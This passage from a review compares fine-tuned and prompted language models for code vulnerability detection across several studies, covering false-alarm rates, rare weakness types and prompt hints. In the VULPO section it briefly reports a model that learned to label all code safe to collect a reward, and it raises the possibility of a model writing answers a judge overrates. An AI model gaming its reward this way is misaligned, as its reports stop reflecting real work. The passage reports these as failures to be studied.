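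Sultana, Afreen and Eisty (2026), in *LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis*, tested five code-specialised models and five general models from the same families on a balanced version of BigVul. They claim in the abstract that fine-tuning uniformly beat prompting. Fine-tuning did have the highest average F1, at 0.76, compared with 0.58 for zero-shot prompts and 0.56 for few-shot prompts with two examples, but it did not score highest for every model. CodeLlama scored 0.76 zero-shot and 0.75 after fine-tuning, and the listed few-shot scores for Gemma and CodeGemma (0.75 and 0.79) also beat their fine-tuned scores. Those few-shot scores may be mistakes, because they average 0.77, while another table in the paper gives the pair's few-shot average as 0.57.

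The prompted and fine-tuned models in this study also got different information. The fine-tuning data included the developers' commit message for each fix, but the prompts did not. Such a message can name the function and the mistake, and a reviewer looking for an unknown flaw would not have one. The prompts included the weakness type and its description, which might also have hinted at the answer. It is hard to say which difference helped more.

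Sultana and colleagues report only F1 for detection. Flagging everything as flawed would score 0.67, and only four of the twenty prompted runs beat that, including the two doubtful Gemma figures. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5 only matched it. Some of the fine-tuned models clearly learned something, especially an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, which scored 0.93. Models specialised for code were not consistently better or worse than general ones. After fine-tuning, the general DeepSeek model scored 21 points higher than the code model, but it was also more than a year newer.

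The results for Llama 3.1 8B show how much the set-up matters. After fine-tuning on balanced BigVul, the model scored 0.70 in Sultana and colleagues' study and 0.90 or 0.95 in Ouchebara and Dupont's, depending on the form of the answer. That difference of at least 20 points is much larger than the 6-point gap between fine-tuning and prompting the model in Sultana and colleagues' study. Sultana and colleagues stopped training after at most 1,000 steps, enough for about 8,000 functions, or roughly a third of the balanced data, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

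### Counting false alarms

None of these tests shows how many false alarms a detector would raise across a whole program. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure this in *Comparison of Static Application Security Testing Tools and Large Language Models*. They split complete Java, C and Python repositories with known vulnerabilities into functions and had models judge each function separately. Eight of the models, with 3.8 to 8 billion weights, were tested both prompted and fine-tuned. A vulnerability counted as found if the model flagged at least one of the functions involved.

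On Java, the eight fine-tuned models found 73% of the vulnerabilities on average and flagged 19% of all functions. With zero-shot prompts, they found 59% and flagged 52%. On C, the fine-tuned models found 24% and flagged 8%, while the prompted models found 50% and flagged 48%. Flagging 48% of the functions at random would find about 48% of the vulnerabilities, so the prompted models did barely better than chance on C. The fine-tuned models found about three times as many vulnerabilities as random flagging would at the same rate.

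These tests are small. The percentages imply eight Java vulnerabilities, nine in C and ten in Python. None of the models was close to usable, since reading 19% of the Java functions in a test of this size would mean reading something like 77,000 functions for eight flaws. Zhou and colleagues trained on roughly 80% of about 300 vulnerable Java functions and about 100 in C. Fine-tuning on a few hundred flawed functions was enough to beat prompting on Java, which is some evidence against the view that fine-tuning needs plentiful data. Those few hundred covered all vulnerability types together, so the result doesn't show how well fine-tuning works for a type with three examples.

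The prompted models in that study are old and small. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) compared six models that were at or near the frontier in spring 2026 with a specialised model called Defense-LLM. All seven received the same prompt, and a detection counted only if the model also named the correct weakness type. The reported rates imply that the test used 150 functions, 78 vulnerable and 72 safe.

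| Model | Flaws found (of 78) | Safe functions flagged (of 72) | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-LLM | 66 | 7 | 9.7% | 0.904 |
| Codex 5.3 | 64 | 11 | 15.3% | 0.853 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70 | 20 | 27.8% | 0.778 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 24 | 33.3% | 0.707 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71 | 26 | 36.1% | 0.732 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 31 | 43.1% | 0.699 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 33 | 45.8% | 0.680 |

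The abstract gives the frontier models' false positive rates as 10% to 50%, but this is loosely rounded from 15.3% to 45.8%. GPT-5.4 did poorly with its reasoning switched off, and would probably do better with it on.

The paper's five authors all list addresses at SuperIntel, the company that built Defense-LLM, and they argue that security needs specialised models like theirs. They have a direct stake in the result and chose both the test and the competitors, though that doesn't make the numbers wrong. They started from an open model with 80 billion weights and trained it further on generated sequences of attack and defence steps. They do not report the open model's score before this training, so readers can't tell how much the training added.

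Defense-LLM found two more flaws than Codex 5.3 and raised four fewer false alarms, a difference that chance could easily produce with so few functions. Its lead over the other five frontier models on false alarms is much too large to be due to chance. However, four of the six frontier models found more flaws than Defense-LLM. Dahiya and colleagues say they trained their model to answer "benign" when unsure, so part of its advantage comes from a stricter threshold and not necessarily from better understanding of code. Separating the two would require comparing the models at the same false positive rate, or at least prompting the frontier models to be stricter. If only one function in a hundred were flawed, Defense-LLM's precision would drop from 90.4% to about 8%, and Codex's to about 5%.

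The functions come from the test data of *VulnLLM-R* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2025), whose Java part consists entirely of artificial programs from the Juliet suite. Defense-LLM made no errors on Java, but Juliet is public, its programs resemble one another, and Dahiya and colleagues describe no check for overlap between their training data and the test. The C part mixes Juliet programs with real functions. On it, four of the six frontier models found at least 95% of the flaws, but at most 58% of each model's alarms were correct. Ordinary C code is full of pointer arithmetic and manual memory management, which look dangerous even when they are safe.

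*VulnLLM-R* is itself a head-to-head test, and its design is more informative about why training helps. Nie and colleagues, who work at four American universities, trained a seven-billion-weight model to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict:

1. Two larger open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, analysed each training function up to eight times each.
2. The team kept the shortest analysis that reached the correct verdict.
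3. If every attempt failed, they gave the larger models hand-written advice about the weakness type and tried again. For path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder, the advice was to check how the program normalises file paths. This yielded about 30% more usable training data.
4. They trained the small model on the analyses, without the advice.

Nie and colleagues' small fine-tuned model had a higher F1 than prompted OpenAI o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Python, C/C++ and Java, though it saw no Java in training. Training on written reasoning helped, since a copy trained only on verdicts did worse. Nie and colleagues built both the model and the test set, though they removed functions that shared long runs of code with the training data.

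They then ran the models over whole projects, with a tool that let each model look up other functions. In FreeRDP, a remote desktop program, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 1,834 of 3,347 functions, and o3 wrongly flagged 1,057. The trained model had the lowest false positive rate of the three, but it missed some flaws in the web server Nginx that the commercial models found. Some of those detections depended on Nginx details that were not in the prompt, and the team suspects that the commercial models had memorized these details in training.

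### What a shared test set leaves open

On the same test set, Defense-LLM used 218 tokens (word fragments) and 2.3 seconds per function, while Codex used 572 tokens and 21.9 seconds. Retrieval prompting has no training cost, but a prompt with twenty retrieved examples makes the model read twenty extra functions for every one it judges. Zhou and colleagues left out commercial models because scanning millions of functions would have cost too much. A team that reviews a few changes a day need not worry much about running costs, but one that scans whole repositories every night probably should.

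A head-to-head test also shows which model raises too many false alarms, and which is more accurate on average on data like the training data. When researchers split one collection into training and test functions, the fine-tuned model learns patterns specific to that collection, including which projects it covers and how its labels tend to be wrong. The prompted model lacks this information unless its prompt includes examples from the collection. The test therefore favours fine-tuning, but the scores don't show by how much.

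Prompted models may also do badly on unfamiliar code, so they would not necessarily outperform fine-tuned ones there. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) reports F1 scores below 5.5% for four prompted open models in a test closer to real deployment, and few-shot prompts helped only one of them.

Researchers tend to remove rare weakness types before testing. Trad and Chehab kept four types partly because the data represented them consistently, and Nie and colleagues excluded types that are rarely observed or have very few examples. This makes sense if the aim is a reliable average, but it removes the cases for which people recommend prompting. Where rare types stay in, as in BigVul and PrimeVul, they barely affect the overall score.

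Results broken down by vulnerability type would help, but almost none of these studies reports them. Trad and Chehab pooled their four types. Sultana and colleagues reported one F1 per model, and Ouchebara and Dupont list an analysis by type as future work. Dahiya and colleagues gave scores by programming language and named a few pairs of types that all the models confused, such as weak cryptography and hard-coded credentials. Nie and colleagues reported separate results for types absent from training, but only as a group. Zhou and colleagues compared individual types, but only for fine-tuned models, pooling the results of the best two models for each language. These models found every buffer error of type CWE-119 and none of the SQL injections (CWE-89) or infinite loops (CWE-835). The test set had 27 vulnerabilities, so each of these results can involve only a few cases.

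The prompted setups are also weaker than they need to be. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B date from 2024, and the ten models in Sultana's study date from 2023 to January 2025. Only Dahiya and colleagues used strong recent models, but they prompted them without worked examples or retrieval. No study here compared a current frontier model using a good retrieval prompt with a fine-tuned model, which is the comparison a team choosing between the two today would want.

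None of these tests varied the number of labelled examples, though the disagreement is about that number. One could take a flaw type with many labelled examples, such as use after free, and fine-tune on 0, 5, 50 and 500 of them while keeping the training data for other types fixed. The prompted model would retrieve from the same examples. If fine-tuning did better only at 500, the usual advice to prompt when examples are scarce would be about right for most of the CWE list. If it already did better at 0, because training on other memory errors carries over, that advice would be wrong even for types with no examples.

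## Tests on weakness types that are rare in or absent from the training data

The closest available evidence comes from several groups that scored models separately on weakness types with few or no training examples. Models fine-tuned on labels did badly on these types. In one test, fine-tuning on written reasoning carried over to them much better, but the code was easier than what a reviewer would face.

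### Types with few examples

*The Devil is in the Tails* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2023) was an early measurement of how much worse fine-tuned models do on rare labels. The team fine-tuned two small code models, CodeBERT and CodeT5, and tested the best specialised system for each of three software tasks. In the security task, a model read a fix and named the weakness type it repaired. The data held 6,541 fixes from 1,560 open-source projects, covering 113 types. The paper defines the "head" as the most frequent labels that together cover half the samples, and the "tail" as the rest. The head contained only six weakness types, and the 107 in the tail included 14 of the 25 that MITRE ranked as most dangerous in 2022.

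Across the three tasks, the models did between 30% and 254% worse on the tail. These percentages must be relative to the tail score, because a score can't fall by more than 100%, so the models did 1.3 to 3.5 times as well on the head. TreeVul, the specialised system for naming weakness types, was right for 73.1% of all fixes and 88.5% of those for cross-site scripting, which made up 15.8% of the data. It was right for 11.1% of fixes for incorrect authorization (CWE-863), which made up 1.3% of the data. The whole dataset has only about 85 fixes of that type, so the test must have included very few.

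Zhou, Kim and colleagues also tried two training methods from image recognition that give rare examples more weight. These had improved accuracy on rare images by 9% and 29%, but the gains on software data were 0.3% to 1.4%. They had more success with a classifier that predicts whether an input belongs to the tail, which was right 67% to 84% of the time. They suggest using it to warn people that a prediction may be unreliable.

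Rarity is probably not the only reason for TreeVul's low score on incorrect authorization. Code with this flaw checks permissions wrongly, and a reader can't see the mistake without knowing who should have access. The study shows that fine-tuned models do poorly on rare types, but it included no prompted models, so it doesn't show whether they do better.

*VulInstruct* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares prompted and fine-tuned models on rare weakness types. Its system prompts DeepSeek-V3 and adds rules about what safe code must do. A language model wrote many of these rules in advance by comparing the code before and after 1,338 past fixes. One fix was for the libgadu library, which accepted a server's security certificate without checking that it belonged to the right server. The resulting rule requires programs to verify the hostname, and it helped the system find the same omission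 in another program, e2guardian.

VulInstruct also searches 173,070 CVE records for older flaws in the same project or the same kind of software, and has the model turn the relevant ones into further rules. This could help with rare weakness types because the search selects records by software rather than by weakness type, so a rule learned from a common type can apply to a rare one. It could also help because CVE records describe flaws in words, including flaws whose code is not in any dataset.

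The team tested on PrimeVul and ranked the 62 weakness types in the test by number of samples. The 31 more common types made up 91.7% of the vulnerable functions, and the 31 rarer types made up the remaining 8.3%. A flaw counted as found only if GPT-5 judged that the model had also explained its cause correctly.

| System | Type of system | Found, 31 commoner types | Found, 31 rarer types | Relative drop |
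|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulInstruct | Prompted, with retrieved rules | 38.4% | 28.8% | 25% |
| GPTLens | Prompted, with several model roles | 25.8% | 24.9% | 3% |
| VulTrial | Fine-tuned GPT-4o, with several model roles | 21.4% | 14.4% | 33% |

These results fit the argument for prompting. GPTLens uses no labelled examples and hardly did worse on the rare types, while the fine-tuned VulTrial lost a third of its score. However, the rare types make up only 8.3% of the roughly 420 vulnerable functions, which is about 35 functions, or barely more than one per type. VulInstruct found about ten of them, GPTLens nine and VulTrial five. If VulTrial had found two or three more, its score would not have dropped. VulTrial also runs on a different base model from the other two, so fine-tuning may not explain the difference.

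These percentages also do not account for false alarms. On the whole test, VulInstruct classified both versions correctly in 17.2% of vulnerable-patched pairs and got both wrong in 9.8%, for a net score of 7.4 points. This was the best result among the systems Zhu and colleagues compared, but VulInstruct was still far from reliable. Its overall F1 fell from 45.0% to 36.5% when the team replaced the derived rules with raw CVE descriptions.

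### Types missing from the training labels

If fine-tuning teaches a model each weakness type separately, it should help most with the types in its training labels. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) tested this with a benchmark called CWE-Trace. It contains pairs of vulnerable and patched code for 417 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, covering 74 weakness types. Two reviewers checked the pairs and kept the surrounding code that a reader would need, such as definitions from other files. The benchmark excludes types with only one example, so the very rarest types are missing. The team split the pairs by date, with 314 from 2024 or earlier and 103 from 2025.

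The two researchers tested eight untuned models and fifteen fine-tuned ones, which they made by training three open models (Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 32B) on each of five public datasets with LoRA. Each model judged whether a piece of code was vulnerable, once without a hint and once with one, such as "check for use after free". All the prompts were zero-shot. An abstention counted as an error, and guessing would score 50%.

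CodeLlama, an untuned model with seven billion weights, had the highest overall score, 52.1%. The best fine-tuned model scored 50.4%. In a test of this size, luck could easily produce CodeLlama's two-point lead over guessing.

Models with 50% accuracy can behave very differently, so Zibaeirad and Vieira also report a signed measure of bias, the share of vulnerable code that a model flags minus the share of patched code that it clears. On the older pairs, GPT-4.1-mini flagged 5.7% of the vulnerable code without a hint and 8.0% with one, averaging 6.85%. It cleared 93.6% and 91.1% of the patched code, averaging 92.35%. Its bias is 6.85 − 92.35 = −85.5 points, so it answered "safe" almost regardless of the code. DeepSeek-R1 had a bias of +94.8 because it flagged nearly everything. A bias near zero doesn't prove skill, since random guessing would also produce it.

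The table gives results on the older pairs, in per cent except for the bias.

| Model | Vulnerable flagged, no hint | Patched cleared, no hint | Vulnerable flagged, with hint | Patched cleared, with hint | Bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.7 | 93.6 | 8.0 | 91.1 | −85.5 | 49.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 88.2 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 73.9 | +11.9 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.1 | 4.5 | 98.7 | 0.7 | +94.8 | 50.0 |
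| CodeLlama | 75.9 | 21.2 | 92.3 | 11.2 | +67.8 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.6 | 36.6 | 0.0 | 18.8 | −26.9 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on LineVul | 22.3 | 75.2 | 24.2 | 77.1 | −52.9 | 49.7 |

Hints that named the weakness to look for changed some models' answers a lot without making them more accurate. Mistral labeled most code vulnerable without a hint and safe with one, and its accuracy fell by about two points. Averaged over the eight untuned models, the hint lowered accuracy by half a point. This is evidence against prompting for rare types by only naming the weakness. Longer descriptions, worked examples and retrieval might do better, but this study didn't test them.

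Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 27 to 42 points, and on the 2025 pairs the gains were nearly the same for types inside and outside the training labels. These gains came from answering more often, not from successful transfer. On the older pairs, the untuned model abstained on 63% of the questions, while the fine-tuned versions answered 80% to 96% of them. The answers they gave were right only 50% to 52% of the time, which is no better than chance. The other two models mostly got worse on both groups of types. The drops for DeepSeek-R1 are hard to interpret because the untuned version appears to be a smaller model than the one the team fine-tuned.

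The fine-tuned models may never have learned to detect flaws at all. Zibaeirad and Vieira report that the models also scored near chance on a balanced check of the training data itself. The researchers blame the labels, which in these datasets often mark one function from a fix as vulnerable and dozens of others from the same fix as safe. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of fine-tuning fails on kernel code. It is weak evidence about how far successful fine-tuning would transfer to other types of flaws, because a model can't transfer a skill it hasn't learned.

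The VDISC dataset has about 83,000 vulnerable functions but labels only five weakness types, and training on it helped the models name a flaw's exact type only when the flaw was one of those five. On those types, accuracy rose by 33.3 percentage points for two of the models and 26.7 for the third. On all other types, the models did no better than before or slightly worse, as one would expect if a model learns each type separately. However, only 15 of the older flaws belonged to the five types, so the gains amount to five more correct answers for two models and four for the third.

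Fine-tuning on yes/no labels could also make a model worse at identifying weakness types. Devign, another of the five datasets, doesn't label types. After training on it, Llama 3.1 was 49 points worse at placing the 2025 flaws in the right Pillar, the broadest level of the CWE list. Zibaeirad and Vieira call this catastrophic forgetting. But the model gave usable verdicts on only about 4% of the detection questions, so the training may have damaged its ability to answer in general. DeepSeek-R1 got better at choosing the Pillar after training on Devign, so yes/no labels don't always have this effect.

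The paper gives two figures for how often models name the exact weakness type and doesn't explain the difference. The share is below 1.3% in the abstract, but in the body the best untuned model, GPT-4.1-mini, reaches 14.71% on the 2025 flaws. Judging by the reported counts, about a third of those flaws are use after free, so a program that always gave that answer would have done better than even the higher figure. The best score for naming the Pillar, 61.0%, is barely above the 60.2% that a program would get by always naming the most common Pillar.

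The split by date made almost no difference. The untuned models averaged 44.3% on flaws from before 2025 and 44.7% on later ones. About 60% of the older vulnerabilities also appear in at least one of the fine-tuning datasets, and the fine-tuned models did no better on those. This is partly because two datasets can list the same CVE number but contain different code. For all eight overlapping vulnerabilities that the team traced in the LineVul dataset, the training portion contained only safe functions. But a model that scores at chance on old flaws has little room to do worse on new ones, so this result can't show that memorization is harmless in general.

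All these models are small or date from 2025 or earlier, and kernel code is unusually hard. The scores probably understate how well current frontier models would do on the same pairs.

### Fine-tuning on written reasoning

The best evidence for transfer comes from VulnLLM-R, a seven-billion-parameter model that Nie and colleagues trained on written reasoning from two larger models. They gave those models hand-written advice on 19 weakness types. They also had one of the larger models summarise each analysis, and trained the small model again on the summaries. At test time, the small model answers four times, collects the two to five weakness types it has suggested, and decides whether one of them applies.

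The training data covered 18 weakness types in Python and 31 in C and C++. The test data also included material absent from the training data: six more types in Python, 14 more in C and C++, and programs in Java. Nie and colleagues compared the model with two other versions, one trained on verdicts alone and the other trained on the reasoning of both larger models without filtering out wrong answers or adding the summaries. The scores are F1, and a detection counted only if the model named the right weakness type.

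| Training | Python, all types | Python, held-out types | C, all types | C, held-out types | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered and summarised reasoning | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.737 | 0.776 | 0.870 |
| Verdicts only | 0.797 | 0.497 | 0.784 | 0.683 | 0.727 |
| Unfiltered reasoning | 0.675 | 0.580 | 0.570 | 0.359 | 0.690 |

The model trained on verdicts had the highest F1 across all types in both Python and C, which complicates the team's general claim that training on reasoning works better. It lost this advantage on types it hadn't trained on, where its F1 dropped by 30 points (37.6%) in Python and by 12.9% in C. The F1 of the model trained on filtered reasoning barely fell on the held-out types in Python and rose slightly in C.

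The version trained on unfiltered reasoning lost 37% of its F1 on the held-out weakness types in C, so training on reasoning wasn't enough by itself. The reasoning probably has to be correct for a small model to learn something useful from it.

The test design makes this result weaker than it looks. The team left rare types out of its data altogether, so the held-out types are ones it deliberately removed from training, and they are common enough to appear in public benchmarks. A truly rare type might involve unusual code or an unusual kind of mistake. Some held-out types may also be closely related to trained ones. When the team tested whole projects, it merged use after free with double free (CWE-415) because the two can be hard to tell apart. A model that learns one does not have to generalise much to recognise the other.

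The Python test has 142 functions, half of them vulnerable, spread over 24 types. If the types have similar numbers of functions, the six held-out types have about 36 between them. Changing about six answers could then produce a gap as large as the one between 0.719 and 0.497. With so few functions, a real drop of ten points could also easily go unnoticed, so the similarity between 0.719 and 0.723 is less impressive.

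The C test is larger, with 1,282 functions, so its results are more reliable. But the model did better on the held-out types than on all types together, which suggests the held-out types were easier. Comparing versions of the model on the same held-out functions avoids this problem, and the version trained on filtered reasoning still leads, 0.776 to 0.683.

The Java result is the least convincing because all 5,809 test samples are Juliet programs, as are some of the C and C++ training samples. Nie and colleagues removed comments, renamed telltale functions and deleted samples that shared 20 or more consecutive tokens with the training data. The overlap check catches copied code but would rarely catch the same artificial pattern written in another language, so the model may have learned what Juliet flaws look like and recognised them in Java.

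The held-out scores also cover only versions of the team's own model, not OpenAI o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet prompted on the same functions. The experiment is evidence that one kind of fine-tuning transfers better than another, but not that either beats prompting on a weakness type with no training examples.

### Reasoning-trained models on real code

Another group, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), tested VulnLLM-R on real C and C++ functions in *VULPO*. They built a dataset of 19,700 samples from real fixes, added code from elsewhere in each repository, and kept the newest tenth for testing. An answer on vulnerable code counted as correct only if another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, found that it identified the specific flaw in the CVE record. The table includes the net score on vulnerable-patched pairs.

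| Model | Pairs right | Pairs reversed | Net | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untuned | 7.45% | 3.76% | 3.69 | 15.20% |
| VulnLLM-R, 7B | 5.08% | 3.57% | 1.51 | 12.18% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with the R2Vul method | 5.36% | 7.96% | −2.60 | 12.26% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on filtered reasoning | 14.95% | 2.97% | 11.98 | 28.26% |
| VULPO, 4B | 22.60% | 6.24% | 16.36 | 40.09% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 22.16% | 2.61% | 19.55 | 39.58% |
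| DeepSeek-V3.1, prompted | 22.50% | 1.95% | 20.55 | 39.64% |

VulnLLM-R did worse than Qwen3-4B, an untuned model about half its size. In 90% of the pairs, it reported the target flaw in neither the vulnerable version nor the patched one. Li, Yu and colleagues were promoting a competing model. They also scored more strictly than VulnLLM-R's developers did, so the two studies' F1 scores aren't comparable. Still, a model that had learned to reason about security in general should at least have beaten Qwen3-4B.

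VULPO itself starts from Qwen3-4B and trains it in two stages. The first is ordinary fine-tuning on filtered reasoning from a larger model. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight answers for each function and the training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A judge model scores each answer against the CVE description and the fix:

1. A correct verdict earns 0.4 and a wrong one costs 0.4, and a wrong verdict ends the scoring.
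2. Pointing to the right code adds up to 0.2.
3. Explaining the cause correctly adds up to 0.4.

A correct verdict with the right explanation and a partly right location scores 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.9, while a lucky guess scores 0.4. The method also gives more weight to vulnerable functions and to functions the model usually gets wrong.

When Li, Yu and colleagues rewarded their model only for the correct verdict, it performed worse than it had after the first training stage. When they rewarded it only for naming the correct weakness type, it learned to label all code safe, since that is easier than naming a type. Nie and colleagues had a similar failure with reinforcement learning and abandoned it after their model missed far more flaws.

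VULPO's F1 is slightly higher than those of the two large prompted models, but its net score is three to four points lower because it reverses more pairs. That is impressive for a model with four billion weights, but it doesn't show an advantage over prompting a much larger one. The same judge supplied the training rewards and scored the final test, so VULPO could have learned to write answers that this judge overrates. When the team rescored the test with a different judge, the share of pairs VULPO got right barely changed, at 22.3%.

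The paper charts results by weakness type only for the major types in the dataset. VULPO found a larger share of use-after-free flaws, double frees and race conditions (CWE-362) than the other models did. Detecting these flaws requires tracking events over time. All the models did fairly well on unchecked buffer copies (CWE-120) and integer overflows (CWE-190), which tend to have recognisable code. None did well on improper access control (CWE-284), the broader category that includes the incorrect authorization flaws TreeVul struggled with. Some types are evidently hard for models for reasons other than a lack of examples, so a study that compares common types with rare ones can easily confuse the effect of rarity with those other reasons.

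Li, Yu and colleagues also tested the models on 31 pairs from vulnerabilities fixed after every model's training cutoff. VULPO ranked above DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and close to GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1, much as in the main test. With only 31 pairs, a single pair changes a model's score by about three percentage points, so only large differences are informative. The similar ranking makes it less likely that VULPO's results come from memorized vulnerabilities, but it provides little evidence about how the model handles new weakness types.

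### Why reasoning might transfer, and what would refute it

A model that trains on labels alone can learn any feature that predicts the label, such as a function name, a coding style or the length of the code. That feature may be useless for a weakness type that the training data doesn't include. A written analysis gives the model many more words to predict, and those words describe steps that several weakness types share. To find a use after free, a reviewer looks for the place where the program releases memory, follows every pointer to that memory, and checks whether the program uses one of them later. To find a double free, the reviewer takes the same first two steps and then checks whether the program releases the memory again. A model that has learned these steps needs only the definition of double free to find one.

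There are at least two other explanations for VulnLLM-R's results. Training on verdicts might make a model forget what it already knew about other types, as may have happened to Llama 3.1 after training on Devign, while training on text might preserve that knowledge. In that case, reasoning wouldn't teach anything transferable, and the untuned model would do just as well on held-out types if it answered in the same format. The held-out types also may not have been fully absent from training. Analyses of safe code often rule out several weaknesses by name, and Nie and colleagues print one that rules out null pointer errors, buffer overflows and use after free in an Nginx function. Such analyses could teach a model about types that appear in none of its labels.

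A small model doesn't automatically learn to reason from a larger model's explanations. The R2Vul method also trains on written reasoning, but it gives the larger model the correct label before asking for an explanation. In tests by Li, Yu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B did worse after R2Vul training than before it. They suspect that the larger model wrote explanations to fit the label, which taught the small one to produce plausible analyses without working anything out.

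Mukhtar, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *VULREAD*, found a related problem with rare types. Models often flagged the right function but labeled it as a common or closely related type. In one example, R2Vul correctly flagged a memory leak (CWE-401), then described a different memory error and cited an unrelated vulnerability. Their method bases the training explanations on a map of how weakness types relate. For each function, a larger model writes one explanation that fits the correct type and one that doesn't, and the small model learns to prefer the first.

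This improved F1 averaged over weakness types by about 30% and F1 over all samples by about 18%. The larger gain in the average over types suggests that rare types benefited most, and that ordinary reasoning data had worked less well for them. The results do not cover types with no training examples.

A convincing test of transfer would hold out a whole branch of the CWE hierarchy, so that no close relative of a test type appears in training. It would also remove every analysis that mentions the held-out types from the training data, and test on real vulnerable-patched pairs instead of Juliet programs. Researchers would then compare four versions of one model: untuned, prompted with a description of the type, fine-tuned on verdicts, and fine-tuned on reasoning. If the version trained on reasoning did no better than the one trained on verdicts, the case for transfer would be wrong. If it beat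 the version trained on verdicts but not the prompted one, training on reasoning would have limited the damage from fine-tuning, but there would still be no reason to fine-tune for rare types.

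## Experiments on what security knowledge in the prompt does

A model that has seen few examples of a rare weakness type has to rely on its general training or the prompt for knowledge of that type. Researchers have tried adding lists of weakness types, worked examples, explanations of past vulnerabilities and instructions on how to reason to the prompt. Some of these raised scores a lot, but nearly always on common types.

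Security knowledge in a prompt can change a model's answer in several ways. Suppose a function frees a buffer when an error occurs and reads it further down. If the prompt mentions use after free, the model may check the order of those two steps, which it was already capable of doing but might not have done without the mention. The same mention can cause a false alarm in a similar function that never touches the buffer after freeing it, because it biases the model toward reporting a flaw. The prompt can also supply a fact the model lacks, for example that a helper function in the project frees whatever it receives.

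These differences matter for rare types of flaw. If the prompt only has to direct the model's attention, a name or short definition from the CWE list is enough, and the number of available examples hardly matters. If the model lacks a fact, someone must already have discovered it and written it down, which is less likely for a rare type. When a test reports only recall or F1, an increase in false alarms can look like an improvement.

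### Naming weakness types

*An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts with a list of defect types on code from the OpenStack and Qt reviews. The team gave models 534 whole files, each with a defect that a reviewer had pointed out, and rated the answers by hand. An answer was useful if it identified the reviewer's defect at least roughly, and misleading if it reported nothing or gave no help. The team rated an answer uncertain if it reported only other defects, which they could not confirm.

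One prompt asked for security defects. Another added the numbers and names of the ten Pillars of the CWE hierarchy, which are broad weakness types. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Model | Prompt | Useful | Misleading | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in ChatGPT, May 2024 | Plain | 8.5% | 57.9% | 33.6% |
| GPT-4 in ChatGPT, May 2024 | With list | 12.9% | 41.1% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | Plain | 11.9% | 32.8% | 55.3% |
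| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | With list | 10.9% | 26.6% | 62.5% |

The list of CWE types clearly helped GPT-4, which went from about 36 useful answers to 54 on some 420 files. Its misleading answers fell by 17 percentage points, but about three quarters of that drop was matched by a rise in uncertain answers. The list mostly made GPT-4 report more things. Some of these may be real defects that the reviewers missed and others may be false alarms. The test can't show which, because every file had a known defect and there were no clean files for comparison. Telling GPT-4 to use the CWE as a reference, without listing any types, left its useful share almost unchanged at 8.9%.

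With DeepSeek-R1, the list raised the useful share from 7.8% to 9.3% in Python but lowered it from 15.5% to 12.3% in C and C++. Yu and colleagues suggest that the list fits race conditions, which make up 65% of the Python defects, better than it fits C and C++ defects such as integer overflow. This isn't very convincing, because in MITRE's hierarchy both race conditions and integer overflows have a parent on the list. It seems at least as likely that DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, already considers such broad categories without being told to. If so, a list this general would probably do even less for a newer model, since both models are well behind current ones.

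Telling a model which type of flaw the code contains is a much stronger hint. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four WordPress plugins. Each had one publicly known flaw: a path traversal, an SQL injection, a stored cross-site scripting flaw or a remote code execution. Six models worked as agents with access to the plugin's full source code. The five prompts ranged from little more than "Find vuln." to a detailed role description with a four-step workflow, and two of them named the correct type of flaw.

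The team ran every combination three times, producing 360 reports, and checked each report for the known flaw. Each run of a model covers twenty combinations of plugin and prompt, so one extra detection raises that run's detection rate by five percentage points. The last column shows how many of the twenty combinations had the same outcome in all three runs.

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Same outcome every time |
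|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 70% | 65% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 50% | 45% | 95% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 50% | 35% | 60% | 75% |
| Codex GPT-5.4 | 45% | 50% | 45% | 85% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 35% | 30% | 45% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35% | 35% | 35% | 50% |

For half of the combinations, Qwen 3.5 found the flaw in some runs and missed it in others, although its detection rates alone make it look perfectly stable. Someone who runs each prompt only once could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the wording. Some comparisons in this study carry the same risk, since each model ran each prompt only twelve times. For example, MiniMax did best with the short general prompt and worst with the long prompt that named the flaw, but this difference may be due to chance alone.

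Across all the models, prompts that named the flaw did better than open-ended ones, while long, structured prompts did about as well as short ones. Neef and colleagues argue that naming the flaw is fair because a reviewer could repeat the prompt for each of the most common and dangerous types. That might work for a dozen types. But if a reviewer repeated it for all 956 entries on the CWE list, and each prompt raised a false alarm on 1% of safe plugins, a safe plugin would get nearly ten false alarms on average. The real false-alarm rate is unknown because the team could not check the more than 1,600 findings in its reports for correctness. CWE-Trace tested type hints on weaker models, with patched code as well as flawed code, and the hints did not improve accuracy.

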